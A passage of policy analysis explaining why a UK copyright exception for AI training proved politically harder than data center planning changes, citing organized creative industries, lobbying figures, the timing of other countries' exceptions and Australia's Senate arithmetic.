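British ministers could change planning policy, designate growth zones and take over planning decisions under existing laws. A copyright exception for commercial AI training would almost certainly need a new act, which would give opponents months of debates and votes in which to resist it. The Lords had used debates and votes to resist the government on copyright even during a bill about another subject. But the need for legislation only partly explains the difference, because Labour had a very large majority in the Commons and could have passed an exception if it had been willing to accept the political damage.

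The proposed copyright exception was politically difficult because the people who stood to lose from it were well organized. Each data center has different neighbors, who may hear about it only when the developer applies for permission and then have to find a lawyer. Publishers, record companies and film studios would all have been affected by the exception at once, and they already had permanent trade associations. Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned with them. The government has valued the creative industries at more than £120 billion a year, while the trade group techUK puts data centers at £4.7 billion. The larger figure includes software companies, some of which would gain from an exception, but ministers still could not dismiss the sector as minor.

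Ministers also heard less from people who might object to data centers. Businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organizations at ministerial meetings on the subject between July 2024 and June 2026, according to EuropeanPowell. Residents may become harder to ignore as more projects arrive. A £10 billion campus at Blyth in the North East should create about 400 permanent on-site jobs, or one for every £25 million, so a developer has few ways to win over the neighbors. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes increasing opposition, and the October covenant was partly an attempt to answer it.

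Timing matters for copyright too. Japan, Singapore and the EU created their exceptions before most authors and musicians had reason to fear a machine that could write or compose. Publishers and record companies put most of their effort into other parts of the EU's 2019 directive, such as the liability of video platforms. Governments that took up the question after 2022 have had to deal with authors and musicians who know what they might lose.

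Australia's government will also need legislation. It does not have a majority in the Senate, so it needs votes from either the conservative opposition or the Greens, both of which attacked the leaked proposals in September.
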